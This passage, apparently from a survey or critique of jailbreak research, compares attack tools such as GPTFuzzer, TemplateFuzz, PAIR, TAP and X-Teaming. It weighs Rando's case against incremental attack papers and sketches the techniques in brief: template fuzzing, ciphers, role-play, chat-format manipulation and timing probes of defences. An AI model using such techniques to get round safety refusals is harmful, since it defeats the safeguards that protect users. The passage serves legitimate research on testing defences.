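Several of the tools already described do badly on this test. PAPILLON removes the need to collect templates but still relies on role-play and fiction. MetaCipher mainly adds more ciphers and a better way to choose among them. TurboFuzzLLM saves many queries, which is useful to testers, but it starts from the same handwritten templates as GPTFuzzer.

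Yu and colleagues introduce GPTFuzzer with an old template that works again after a small change, which is the kind of result Rando discounts. Their finding that failed templates could lead to working ones is more informative.

MasterKey's trained attacker mostly rewrites known prompts, but its use of response times to study hidden defences was new. TemplateFuzz adds more to earlier work than most papers do. ChatBug had already shown that changing the chat format could jailbreak a model, but in TemplateFuzz, Shen and colleagues identified which parts of the format mattered and found that models could stop refusing while keeping nearly all their accuracy.

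The main reply to Rando is that defences need repeated testing with attacks that adapt to them. For example, a developer who tested the R2D2 defence only with GCG would have thought it worked, but PAIR and TAP still succeeded on most questions.

But this is a better argument for rerunning attacks than for publishing new ones. PAIR and TAP already existed, and their results were enough to show that R2D2 wasn't safe. TurboFuzzLLM later did even better, but that didn't change the conclusion.

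New attacks matter more when the old ones stop finding weaknesses. In OpenRT's tests, GPTFuzzer got no answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, while X-Teaming succeeded on almost half of the questions. A developer who relied on GPTFuzzer would have missed a serious weakness. Rando's standard favours attacks on systems that seem robust, so it allows for papers like X-Teaming. His objection applies much more to a paper that raises the success rate against a model from 90% to 95%.

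Rando also records objections from colleagues. Some argue that incremental work brings people into the field and builds knowledge that may lead to breakthroughs. He largely agrees, but thinks those people could learn as much on more promising problems. Others point out that researchers are bad judges of their own work's importance, so reviewers should help judge it.

IEEE S&P publishes each accepted paper with a short review that explains why the committee accepted the paper and lists any remaining concerns. For a jailbreak paper, reviewers could use it to state whether the attack exposed a new weakness or only raised the success rate on a known one.
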